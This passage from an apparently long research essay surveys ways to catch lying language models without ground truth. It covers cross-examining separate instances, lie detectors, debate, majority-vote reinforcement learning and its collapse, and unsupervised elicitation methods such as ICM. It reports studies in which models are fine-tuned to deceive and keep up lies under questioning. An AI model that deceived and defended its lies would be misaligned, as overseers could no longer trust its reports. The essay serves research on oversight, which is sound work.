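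This comparison fails if training has taught the model the lie, because the instance with no reason to lie then tells it too. A little training can be enough. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 1,500 question-answer pairs, 300 of which gave misleading answers about a single subject. Without any instruction to deceive, the model then gave false answers to 92% of test questions on that subject and fewer than 5% of the others. They did not test whether these models kept to the same false answers when asked follow-up questions.

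### Interrogating pairs of people

Experiments with people support asking unexpected questions more than they support checking consistency in general. Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson (2003) found in *Partners in Crime* that pairs of liars were at least as consistent with each other as pairs of truth-tellers. The usual explanation is that liars rehearse a story and repeat it, while honest people reconstruct what happened from memory and forget different parts.

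Vrij and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, separately interviewed the members of pairs who said they had eaten lunch together at a restaurant. Some pairs had, and the others were lying. Answers to predictable opening questions did not distinguish the liars from the truth-tellers. But when the interviewer asked where things were in the restaurant, or asked for a drawing of it, the liars' answers matched their partners' less well than the truth-tellers' did. Comparing answers to these unexpected questions correctly classified up to 80% of the pairs, and the drawings worked particularly well.

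Two instances of a model, unlike two people, may well invent the same typical restaurant, with the bar on the left and the toilets at the back, so the method is much less effective on models. But an honest instance with the file in its context can look up a detail again, so honest answers should match more often than human memories do, and a mismatch is stronger evidence that something is wrong than it would be with people.

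### Follow-up questions to language models

An early experiment, *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), had one model cross-examine another about a factual claim. The examiner asked questions, followed up on the answers for up to five rounds and then judged whether the claim was correct. With ChatGPT in both roles and a majority vote over three examinations, the method caught 76–84% of false claims on four sets of questions, and 82–87% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18–36% of false claims.

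Cohen and colleagues credit the follow-ups with much of the success. For GPT-3 on one set of questions, the combined measure of errors caught and false alarms fell from 78.0 to 68.3 without them. But the 78.0 came from the three-way vote, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, so most of the drop may come from losing the vote. The examiner was also the same model as the witness, and could sometimes reject a claim because it had the right answer.

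Cohen and colleagues also read 96 of the examinations. When the examiner accepted a false claim, the witness had usually given it other false answers too. The researchers suggest that in these cases the model holds many wrong facts that are "mutually consistent". In one example, the model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners and, when questioned, added that three edges meet at each corner. Both claims are true of a cube. Asking for the number of edges would not have exposed the mistake, because eight corners with three edges each give 8 × 3 / 2 = 12 edges, and an octahedron also has 12. Asking for the number of faces might have, because a solid with eight corners and 12 edges has six faces, but an octahedron has eight, as its name indicates.

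The witness in these tests had no reason to defend its claim. Even when the researchers had ChatGPT invent false claims, the examiner rejected 87–99% of them, perhaps because the witness went back to answering truthfully once the questioning began. A model that kept lying under questioning would be harder to catch.

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, found that GPT-3.5 stood by its lies more than 80% of the time when they asked questions such as "Are you sure about that?". A version of GPT-3 that they fine-tuned on conversations ending with a lie stood by its lies 47% of the time. Another version, fine-tuned on conversations that also included one follow-up question and a reply defending the lie, did so every time.

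Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore looked for other traces of lying. After each statement, they asked the same 48 yes-or-no questions whatever its topic, resetting the conversation each time. Some questions were nonsense, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" A simple classifier, trained on labelled lies and truths from GPT-3.5, learned which patterns of answers tended to follow a lie. Its score was the probability that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random true statement, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored above 0.99 on new topics and 0.76 when the model lied to achieve a goal in a role-play, for example as a salesperson. It scored 0.42 when the model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion.

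The method has not worked well on newer models. In the 2026 contest, a detector based on unrelated questions averaged 0.567 on the same measure. EleutherAI's own detector, which used a judge with 9 billion parameters to assess models with 27 to 120 billion, averaged 0.926. The judge answered each question before seeing the suspect model's answer, then checked that model's claims against its own knowledge. The contest therefore mostly rewarded fact-checking, which works only where the judge has the relevant knowledge. EleutherAI notes that many of the lies were factual claims of this kind, and that it is unclear how a weaker judge could help with lies about how to weigh evidence.

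Vaugrante and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can extend a lie. They instructed several models to deceive consistently and gave them 600 trivia, translation and maths questions. After each false answer, they set an unrelated task and then asked a follow-up question on the original subject. For translation and maths, the follow-up built on the false answer, so the model had to work out what its lie implied. OpenAI's o1 lied again in 91% of these follow-ups, and 75% of those second lies were consistent with the first, so it maintained about 69% of its lies. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B lied again only 7–8% of the time, and about half of those second lies were consistent with the first.

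Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the weaker results may reflect difficulty with several steps of reasoning. If so, newer models should maintain lies better, though a model may also return to the truth because it has lost track of the instruction. In this test the model could still read its first lie in the conversation. A separate instance would have to produce the same lie without seeing it, so the 69% doesn't show how often o1's lies would stay consistent if separate instances were questioned.

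### Different models, similar mistakes

Models from different families also share many mistakes, as Zhou's judges did, so an overseer who questions a different model instead of a second instance may still not get independent answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

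How much shared mistakes weaken agreement as evidence depends on how often the models are right. Suppose two models each answer four-option questions correctly 70% of the time, err independently of each other, and choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both err. If they agree, the probability that they are right rises from 0.70 to 0.90, close to the 0.94 that random wrong answers would give. On harder questions, where each is right only 30% of the time, agreement lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.23. Agreement is then evidence against the answer, because the models are more likely to make the same mistake than to both be right.

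*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. An overseer without ground truth couldn't just use the best model, because she wouldn't know which one it was.

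Part of this agreement comes from the questions, because even unrelated models will often choose a wrong option that is especially tempting. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options were. After adjusting for this, they still found more shared errors across 38 models and ten benchmarks than chance would produce.

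The researchers also tested a way to choose models that are more independent of each other. They gave all 38 models the same open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, after correcting for how often each character appeared. Texts with more patterns in common compress better together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139). An overseer can use the compression measure without knowing any correct answers, but choosing models this way removes only about half of the shared errors.

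Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions whose outcomes were known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If *n* forecasters have equally large errors with correlation *ρ*, averaging them is as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For Spiro's three models this is about 1.2, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1.3. The correlation probably overstates how far the models share a bias, however. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome produces errors in the same direction for everyone. Two perfect forecasters who both gave a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads would have errors with a correlation of 1.

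These studies all measured ordinary mistakes, many of them on multiple-choice questions. They don't show how often models from different companies would invent the same details for a lie. Invented details could differ more than these mistakes do, because a lie about a private file has no standard wrong answer in the training texts, but that would need a separate test.

### Cross-examination in debate

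In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two instances of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who wins. A dishonest debater can use vague terms and choose their meaning after seeing the objection. For example, it may call a bridge "safe" without saying whether it means in normal traffic or in a flood. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano later added a form of cross-examination in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen the later arguments, so it can't tailor its answer to them. If the copy says that "safe" includes floods and the opponent later denies this, the judge sees the contradiction.

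Even with these questions, honesty may be only a weak equilibrium. This happens if every argument, true or false, has a counterargument that the judge would accept and that a sufficiently able debater could find. If one debater tells the truth, the other can either concede, which counts as a tie, or lie and start a chain of counterarguments that each side is equally likely to win. Both options have the same expected result, so the second debater has no incentive to choose honesty over lying. No scoring rule can fix this in the worst case, because nothing in the arguments distinguishes the honest debater from the dishonest one.

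The objection is much weaker if some true arguments have no convincing false counterargument. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and nobody can defeat a share *s* of true arguments. Lying against an honest opponent then scores −*s* on average, while conceding scores 0, so honesty is strictly better even if *s* is small. False counterarguments may also be harder to find than true ones, so training could favour honesty for a while even if lying would score just as well between perfect debaters, although the advantage might shrink as the debaters improved.

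Computer scientists have shown that questioning separated witnesses can help check mathematical claims. In a multi-prover interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power puts random, related questions to two provers that cannot communicate once the questioning starts. Neither prover knows what the other was asked, so false claims lead to contradictions that the verifier is likely to find. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved around 1990 that this method can check claims whose written proofs would be far too long for the verifier to read. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, so the method would not fail just because two instances of a model share weights. But it does assume a formal claim, for which the verifier knows rules that any false proof must break somewhere, and no such rules exist for a claim about why a company stopped a drug trial.

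## What happens when agreement becomes the training reward

Questioning separate instances tests a model without changing it. If an overseer instead rewards matching answers, training changes the model until its answers match, and those answers can be false. In the simplest version, the overseer asks the model one question many times and rewards the most common answer. In this case, we can calculate which answer training will lead to.

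Zuo and others named the method test-time reinforcement learning in 2025 because it can train a model on the same questions it has to answer. The model answers a question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. A program takes the most common final answer as the label, then gives a reward of 1 to each sample that matches it and 0 to the rest. An update to the weights makes the rewarded samples more likely and the others less likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

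### Why one half is the dividing line

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, calculate the average effect of this loop on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Let *p* be the probability that a sample is right, and suppose that *C* of the *K* samples are right. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. For each unit of learning rate, this moves the log-odds of the right answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by

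√(*C*(*K* − *C*)) / *K*,

upwards if most samples were right and downwards if most were wrong.

With three samples, of which two are right, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. After the adjustment they are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, and the log-odds rise by √2/3, or 0.47. If only one sample is right, the log-odds fall by the same amount. If all three agree, the adjusted rewards are all zero and nothing changes. Two right answers occur with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) and one with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)², so the average push is

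√2 *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

This push is about +0.068 at *p* = 0.6 and −0.068 at *p* = 0.4. It is zero at *p* = 0.5, but that point is unstable because any chance movement away from it tends to grow. The change in *p* itself has a further factor of *p*(1 − *p*), which doesn't affect its direction. If the reward were based on the correct answer instead of the vote, the push would be √2 *p*(1 − *p*), or +0.339 at both 0.6 and 0.4. Using the vote multiplies that by 2*p* − 1, which is negative whenever the model is usually wrong.

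Yang and colleagues prove that the same holds on average for any odd number of samples of three or more. A model that starts with more than half its probability on the right answer becomes certain of it, and one that starts with less than half becomes certain of the wrong answer. Both outcomes are equilibria with full reward, so the starting point determines which one the model reaches. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the probability if the wrong ones split the rest.

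Rewarding agreement can raise accuracy without any ground truth. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on 70 questions and 40% of the time on another 30, for an average accuracy of 54%. If training on one question didn't affect the others, the model would end up always right on the 70 and always wrong on the 30, with an accuracy of 70%. But a majority vote over many samples from the original model would have scored almost 70% without any training, and the trained model would no longer give the right answers it sometimes gave to the other 30 questions.

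### The first few votes

The averages hide the luck in individual runs, where the model may give the less likely answer more often in the first few groups and then be rewarded for it. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated how often the initial runner-up wins. If every answer had its own adjustable score, and the two leading answers started close together, the probability would be roughly

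P( *Y* > *g* / (*σ*√*η*) ),

where *Y* is a standard normal random number, *g* is the initial gap between the two scores, *η* is the size of a training step and *σ* measures the noise in the votes. In their illustration with eight samples per step, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. By the same formula, steps a quarter of the size would cut this to about 15%. Smaller steps thus favour the initial leader more reliably, whether or not it is right.

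The weights of a real network affect many answers at once. Each vote also lowers the scores of unpopular answers, which in turn lowers the score of whichever of the two leading answers is more closely tied to them through the weights. An answer that starts slightly ahead can therefore be less likely to win. Hwang and colleagues measured these ties before training and used them to simulate each run.

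They then trained three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 500 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options. Most runs used a single question and stopped when one option reached a probability of 95%. The simulations were better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes at predicting whether the leading option would win, with Brier scores 0.057 to 0.084 lower. In some runs with several questions, they continued training for 300 steps, and the model did not switch to another answer on any of the 1,792 questions where an option had reached 95%.

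For the smallest Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions, so it would have helped if the runner-up had overtaken the leading answer on those. However, the researchers chose the questions partly by the size of the gap between the two answers, so they were not a random sample. The models also answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, so lock-in may happen at a different point when they reason at length.

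When 64 questions shared the same weights, the answer that initially led won on 68% of them, compared with 83% without sharing. Questions that settled early shifted others towards the same answers, so lock-in on one question can depend on what happens on others.

### When wrong votes cancel

Sharing weights can also help. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared the updates that majority votes produce with those from correct answers, scoring the same samples both ways for five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. An update is a list of changes to the weights, so they compared the directions of two updates using the cosine, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

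Two updates based on correct answers differ if they use different questions. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine between two such updates was 0.606, and the cosine between a majority-vote update and a correct-answer update was nearly the same, 0.600. After correcting for the choice of questions, the researchers estimated a cosine of about 1 for all five models, meaning that on average majority-vote updates moved the weights in the same direction as correct-answer updates.

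The explanation is that each update adds up the effects of many questions. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong majorities do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions. A hundred pushes of equal size add up to only about ten times the size of one if they are unrelated, but a hundred times if they share a direction. Errors from a dropped minus sign, a misread diagram and a confused unit, for example, would mostly cancel, while the effects that the correctly answered questions have in common would accumulate. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority, and the combined update was expected to make the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

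Errors with a common cause don't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the average update direction unchanged. Flipping the same share according to length, so that long correct answers lost their reward and short wrong ones gained one, reduced the cosine between the corrupted and correct updates to 0.29. Flipping 31% this way lowered it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. A consistent liar's errors also have a common cause, because they all follow from the same false state of the world.

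Training with correct answers raised accuracy more than training with vote rewards, even though their directions matched at each step. After 20 steps of 256 questions each, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on a standard set of 500 maths problems, measured by majority vote over 64 samples, had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote rewards and to 84.5% with correct answers. Lock-in could not explain all of the improvement from vote rewards. On the 134 hardest problems, which were not among the training questions, the vote-trained model's majority answer became correct on 13 of the 66 it had previously got wrong, about three times as many as chance variation would produce.

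The comparison of directions left out questions on which all 16 samples were right or all were wrong, because rewarding correct answers gives no update there. That removed 92 of the 256 questions in the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base. If none of the samples is right, a majority vote can only reward a wrong answer, which may partly explain why training on correct answers finished ahead. The errors from successive steps also tended slightly to point the same way. The researchers trained only this one model, and only briefly, so the errors may not keep canceling out in a longer run.

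How often each question was repeated may explain why this study found cancellation and Hwang and colleagues found lock-in. This study's 20 training steps used only a fraction of about 29,000 problems, whereas Hwang and colleagues trained on the same few questions until the answers settled, which gave each wrong vote time to reinforce itself.

### Agreement without accuracy

Longer training can end in collapse, where the model gives much the same answer whatever the question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every maths problem. All its samples agree, so each earns the full reward. This is the constant-answer equilibrium from peer prediction theory. Training doesn't move a model out of it, because identical samples have adjusted rewards of zero.

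Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw this kind of collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. Accuracy improved at first, then fell after 500 steps as the model converged towards a single output. They tested several Qwen and Llama models with 1,024 training questions, and only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics made lasting gains. The tests still relied on some ground truth, because the researchers selected questions that each model answered correctly between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. This excluded questions where the model had no right answer to reinforce.

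Llama-3.2-3B could benefit from majority-vote training after different earlier training. Rahman and colleagues trained its base version on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 problems with full reasoning. Majority-vote training then produced clear improvements, but not when the second stage had used only the final solutions to the same problems. This fits the calculation for a single question, in which the same reward can help or harm depending on where the model starts.

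Agreement can also keep rising after accuracy has levelled off, or reach its ceiling while many answers are still wrong. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Agreement rose much faster with vote rewards than with correct-answer rewards. Accuracy levelled off around step 125, soon after agreement reached its limit. Vote rewards raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, while correct-answer rewards raised it to 62.7%. The gap overstates how much accuracy is lost by using votes, because the model given correct-answer rewards was trained on the test answers and may have memorised some of them.

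An overseer without ground truth would see only the rising agreement. She could watch for warning signs, such as the model giving the same answer to unrelated questions or its samples losing all variety. But the first sign would not appear if the model settled on a different wrong answer for each question.

### Taking the vote from another model

In a self-rewarding loop, a model produces the labels it is trained on, so training reinforces its errors. Co-RL breaks this loop by training two models that share no weights and scoring each one's samples against the other's majority answer.

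Suppose model A gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and model B with probability 0.7, and each gives three samples. If A were rewarded for matching its own majority answer, it would get a push of −0.068, away from the right answer. If each model is rewarded for matching the other's majority instead, A gets a push of about +0.19, because B's majority is right 78% of the time. B gets −0.09, because A's majority is usually wrong. B's probability falls for a while, but A's rises above one half before B's drops below it, and both then rise towards certainty in the right answer.

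Yang and colleagues prove that, if the two models learn at the same rate, both become certain of the right answer when their initial probabilities of giving it add up to more than 1, and of the wrong answer when the sum is less than 1. They emphasise that this makes joint success possible from more starting points, but by symmetry the same is true of joint failure. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.4, the first model would probably have reached the right answer alone, but training with the second leads it to the wrong one.

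The benefit therefore depends on where each model is strong. In the paper's example, one model is right with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2 on half the questions, and the probabilities are swapped on the other half. Separate training leaves each model right on half the questions, while joint training makes both right on all of them. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1 instead, separate training still gives 50%, but joint training gives zero. Joint training helps when the stronger model on a question puts more probability on the right answer than the weaker model puts on the wrong one.

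The table gives the models' average accuracy on seven tests of maths, programming and science, which they took after training on maths problems. In the fourth column, each model learned from a model of another family, and one model in each pair saw reworded versions of the questions.

| Model | Before training | Own majority | Other model's majority | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
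| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Learning from the other model did better than learning from a model's own majority in all four cases, by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points. Its lead over training on correct answers was below one point for three of the models, which is too small to conclude that votes are better than an answer key. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B also improved here when learning from its own majority, but Rahman and colleagues found no such benefit. Different training problems and shorter runs may explain the discrepancy.

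The advantage was much larger late in training. The larger Qwen and Llama models both scored about 22 points higher on the 500 maths problems at the end of joint training than at the end of training on their own votes, which had become unstable by then. On the same problems, the scores used in the averages above differ by only 2 to 5 points. Those scores presumably come from earlier in the self-rewarding runs, before the collapse, and an overseer without correct answers would have to guess when to stop training.

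Differences between the models seem to matter more than the strength of the model supplying the votes. Before training, exactly one of the two answers was right on 29–33% of problems when the models came from different families, but on only 19–25% when a model was paired with a second sample from itself. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4% when trained alongside the smaller Qwen2.5-3B and 58.2% alongside Llama-3.1-8B, even though Llama was weaker than Qwen2.5-7B before training. When Qwen2.5-3B was a fixed teacher instead of training too, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 55.8%.

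Two models can still confirm each other's error if both favour the same wrong answer, and this was common among the models Kim and colleagues compared. But on the maths problems Yang and colleagues examined, pairs from different families gave the same wrong answer only 2–4% of the time. Maths problems have many possible wrong answers, so the rate is likely to be higher for yes-or-no questions or popular misconceptions. Both models could also answer "0" to everything and earn full rewards. The other model's vote makes this collapse harder to start, because a model that drifts towards "0" alone loses its reward, but the collapse is still an equilibrium.

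### From repeated questions to related ones

The same mathematics applies to some checks between different questions. Suppose a model answers "Is 91 prime?" correctly 40% of the time and "Is 91 composite?" correctly 70% of the time. An overseer can score the answers to each question against what the majority answer to the other implies. The average pushes are then the same as for models A and B, so both answers should become correct, whereas rewarding agreement among repeated answers to the first question alone would probably have made the model certain that 91 is prime. However, the assumption that training on one question leaves answers to the other unchanged is less plausible here, because one model answers both.

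This check also prevents one kind of collapse, since a model that answers "yes" to everything contradicts itself. But a model can pass some other checks by always giving the same answer. For example, if the second question asks for twice the quantity in the first, answering "0" to both is consistent. Adding a question that asks for one more than the quantity would catch this, because answering "0" to that as well would be inconsistent.

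The rule that an answer wins if it starts above one half does not carry over to checks in general. Suppose the questions are whether a bill will pass both houses of parliament and whether it will pass the upper house. Answering "yes" to the first and "no" to the second is a contradiction, but the other three combinations are consistent. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that the model says "yes" to the first and second question. If it earns 1 for a consistent pair and 0 for a contradiction, its average reward is

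1 − *a*(1 − *b*).

If both correct answers are "yes", with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, gradient ascent on this reward lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 0.168 on the first question and raises them by 0.126 on the second, per unit of learning rate. Training therefore makes the correct answer to the first question less likely, even though the model already gave it more often than not.

Training on this check also stops once the contradiction disappears, even if the model is still unsure about one of the questions, whereas training on a majority vote continues until every sample agrees. The check is therefore less likely to force the model into certainty, but it allows training to settle on more sets of consistent answers. Enforcing one relation can also make answers worse on others, as happened when ArbitrageForecaster corrected forecasts for negation.

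Wrong votes are less likely to cancel when an overseer builds a batch from related questions. If the model falsely believes that a company is solvent, its answers about the company's debts, suppliers and next year's dividend can all depend on that belief and be rewarded for agreeing with each other. Filling each batch with groups of questions from unrelated topics should weaken the effect, but it would not remove an error that recurs in every topic, such as sycophancy.

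## How a model's prior picks among consistent answer sets

When training rewards answers that match a majority vote, the model's initial probabilities largely determine which answer wins. A model's prior can also determine which of several whole sets of answers is chosen when all are equally free of contradictions. Several methods rely on this when they search for the set of answers that fits together best across many questions, and on standard tests that set is often close to the truth.

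### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and others introduced an early method of this kind, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It ignores what the model says and uses its activations, the numbers the network computes while reading a text. The model reads each yes-or-no question twice, once with "yes" appended and once with "no". A probe, which is a simple formula with adjustable weights, turns the activations from each version into a probability that the version is true. If these probabilities are *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, training the probe minimises the average over all questions of

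(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The left term is the negation check. The right term penalises hedging, because otherwise a probe could pass this check by outputting 0.5 for everything. The loss is zero only if the probe gives one version a probability of 1 and the other 0.

Exchanging *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ on every question leaves the loss unchanged. A probe that labels every answer incorrectly therefore has the same loss as one that labels every answer correctly, which is the relabelling problem from peer prediction. Researchers who test these probes usually report whichever of the two labellings is more accurate, and they need correct answers to choose it.

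Farquhar and others showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that the loss has solutions other than truth and its reverse. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a river, by answering (1, 0) when the question has the property and (0, 1) when it doesn't. The two probabilities always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero for every question.

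The proof allows any probe, but a real probe can find only properties that stand out in the activations, so Farquhar and others tested real probes. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt, probes could learn to detect which word was added instead of telling the answers apart. When a character in the prompt gave an opinion, probes could learn what the character thought.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

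Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement than the negation check. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a batch of claims "True" or "False" and asks how well a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. A pretrained model has only learned to continue text and has had no further training as an assistant. If *x*ᵢ is a claim and *y*ᵢ its label, the score for a set of labels is

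*U* = *α* Σᵢ ln *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions).

The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels. To calculate each term, the researchers put the other labelled claims in the prompt and measured the probability the model gave to the remaining label. They started with a weight *α* of 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was too slow. They used simple rules to identify contradictions. Two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right, and two responses can't each be better than the other.

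The paper illustrates the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The rules allow four sets of labels. Labelling the claims false, true, false, true scores well because a single concept, harmlessness, explains all four labels. The opposite labels also fit a single concept, harmfulness, but the claims use the word "harmless", and the model learned what that word means from ordinary text. The prior can therefore choose between these two sets of labels, which contrast-consistent search does not do.

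Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step.

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, favouring those that share a rule with claims it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keeps the pair with the best score.
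4. It accepts the change if *U* rises. If *U* changes by a negative amount *Δ*, it accepts with probability exp(*Δ*/*T*), where the temperature *T* falls from 10 as the search goes on.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search recover from a poor start. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps. The search can also correct labels it assigned earlier.

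The table shows the test accuracy of Llama 3 models after the researchers gave them each set of labels. The maths task used a model with 8 billion parameters, and the other tasks used one with 70 billion. For helpfulness, one person provided the comparison label for each item, and the test used the majority opinion of four people.

| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search |
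|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct) | 77.0% | – |

The last column uses correct answers to choose both the best network layer and the probe direction, which makes the older method look better than it is. People were right only 60% of the time on the blog posts. That task comes closest to the intended use, in which the model knows more than the people who would otherwise label its training data.

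Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. A different reward model scored the assistants, so the result measures agreement with another model's preferences, not truth. When the researchers tested the Sonnet reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than the one trained on ICM's labels.

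In one control, the researchers randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models given ICM's labels did substantially better than models given the flipped set. ICM's mistakes thus seem to follow the model's own concept of the task, which makes them easier to learn from than random noise. They would then also fit the correct labels around them, so a consistency score is unlikely to reveal them.

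Without the rules against contradictions, ICM nearly always gave every Alpaca claim the same label, a labeling that is easy to predict but useless. On TruthfulQA, dropping the rules lowered accuracy only moderately. In a test with the 8-billion-parameter model, starting with eight wrong labels instead of random ones also lowered TruthfulQA accuracy only moderately.

The paper includes a task designed to make ICM fail. The researchers imagined a reader who prefers any poem containing the word "sun" and used ICM to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing. The failure isn't surprising, because no method could have inferred this taste from the question. But it shows that ICM recovers a concept the model already associates with the task description, whether or not the overseer has the same concept in mind.

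### Simpler methods on the same tests

A high score after a search for coherence doesn't prove that coherence produced it. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined ICM's components and tried simpler procedures on the same data, without calculating mutual predictability. One puts a few randomly labeled claims in the prompt. Another, bootstrapping, starts with the model's unaided predictions, uses some of them as examples in the next prompt, and repeats. The researchers combined bootstrapping with the rules against contradictions.

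The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved. 0% means the method did no better than the untrained model without examples, and 100% means it did as well as using correct labels. The last column shows the results of fine-tuning the model on each method's predictions.

| Method | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

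Random labels don't fit together, so coherence can't explain the gains in the first row. The examples probably help by showing the model what the task is and which words to answer with. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought accuracy to within a percentage point of prompting with correct labels. Better labels made more difference on the maths task, where accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones. Two rounds of bootstrapping closed much of that gap.

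These tests are too easy to reveal whether ICM's explicit search adds much. The comparison also doesn't show that coherence is irrelevant, because each new label in bootstrapping depends on earlier ones, which may raise mutual predictability indirectly.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that TruthfulQA leaked information about the correct answers. The consistency rule in the original experiments forced answers with the same correct label to get the same predicted label. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the wrong answers offered include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. Under the rule, these four must be all true or all false. A model that can rule out London because it is a capital can therefore label the other three false without any information about them. Part of the 90.9% in the earlier table may come from this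 leak.

The prompts in the original experiments also ended with a stray space, which made the models more likely to output a number and probably lowered the scores without ICM. On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a score of about 75% without examples, up from about 65% in the original work, which left much less room for improvement. When they reran ICM on Alpaca with the original code and settings, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 claims.

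With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 more points. The simple methods gained less, usually nothing, and some runs fell to 50–55%. The researchers' explanation is that a small training set mostly brings out what a model already knows, while a large one can teach it something new, which requires information from outside the model. They didn't test ICM with the larger training set.

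### Coherence as description length

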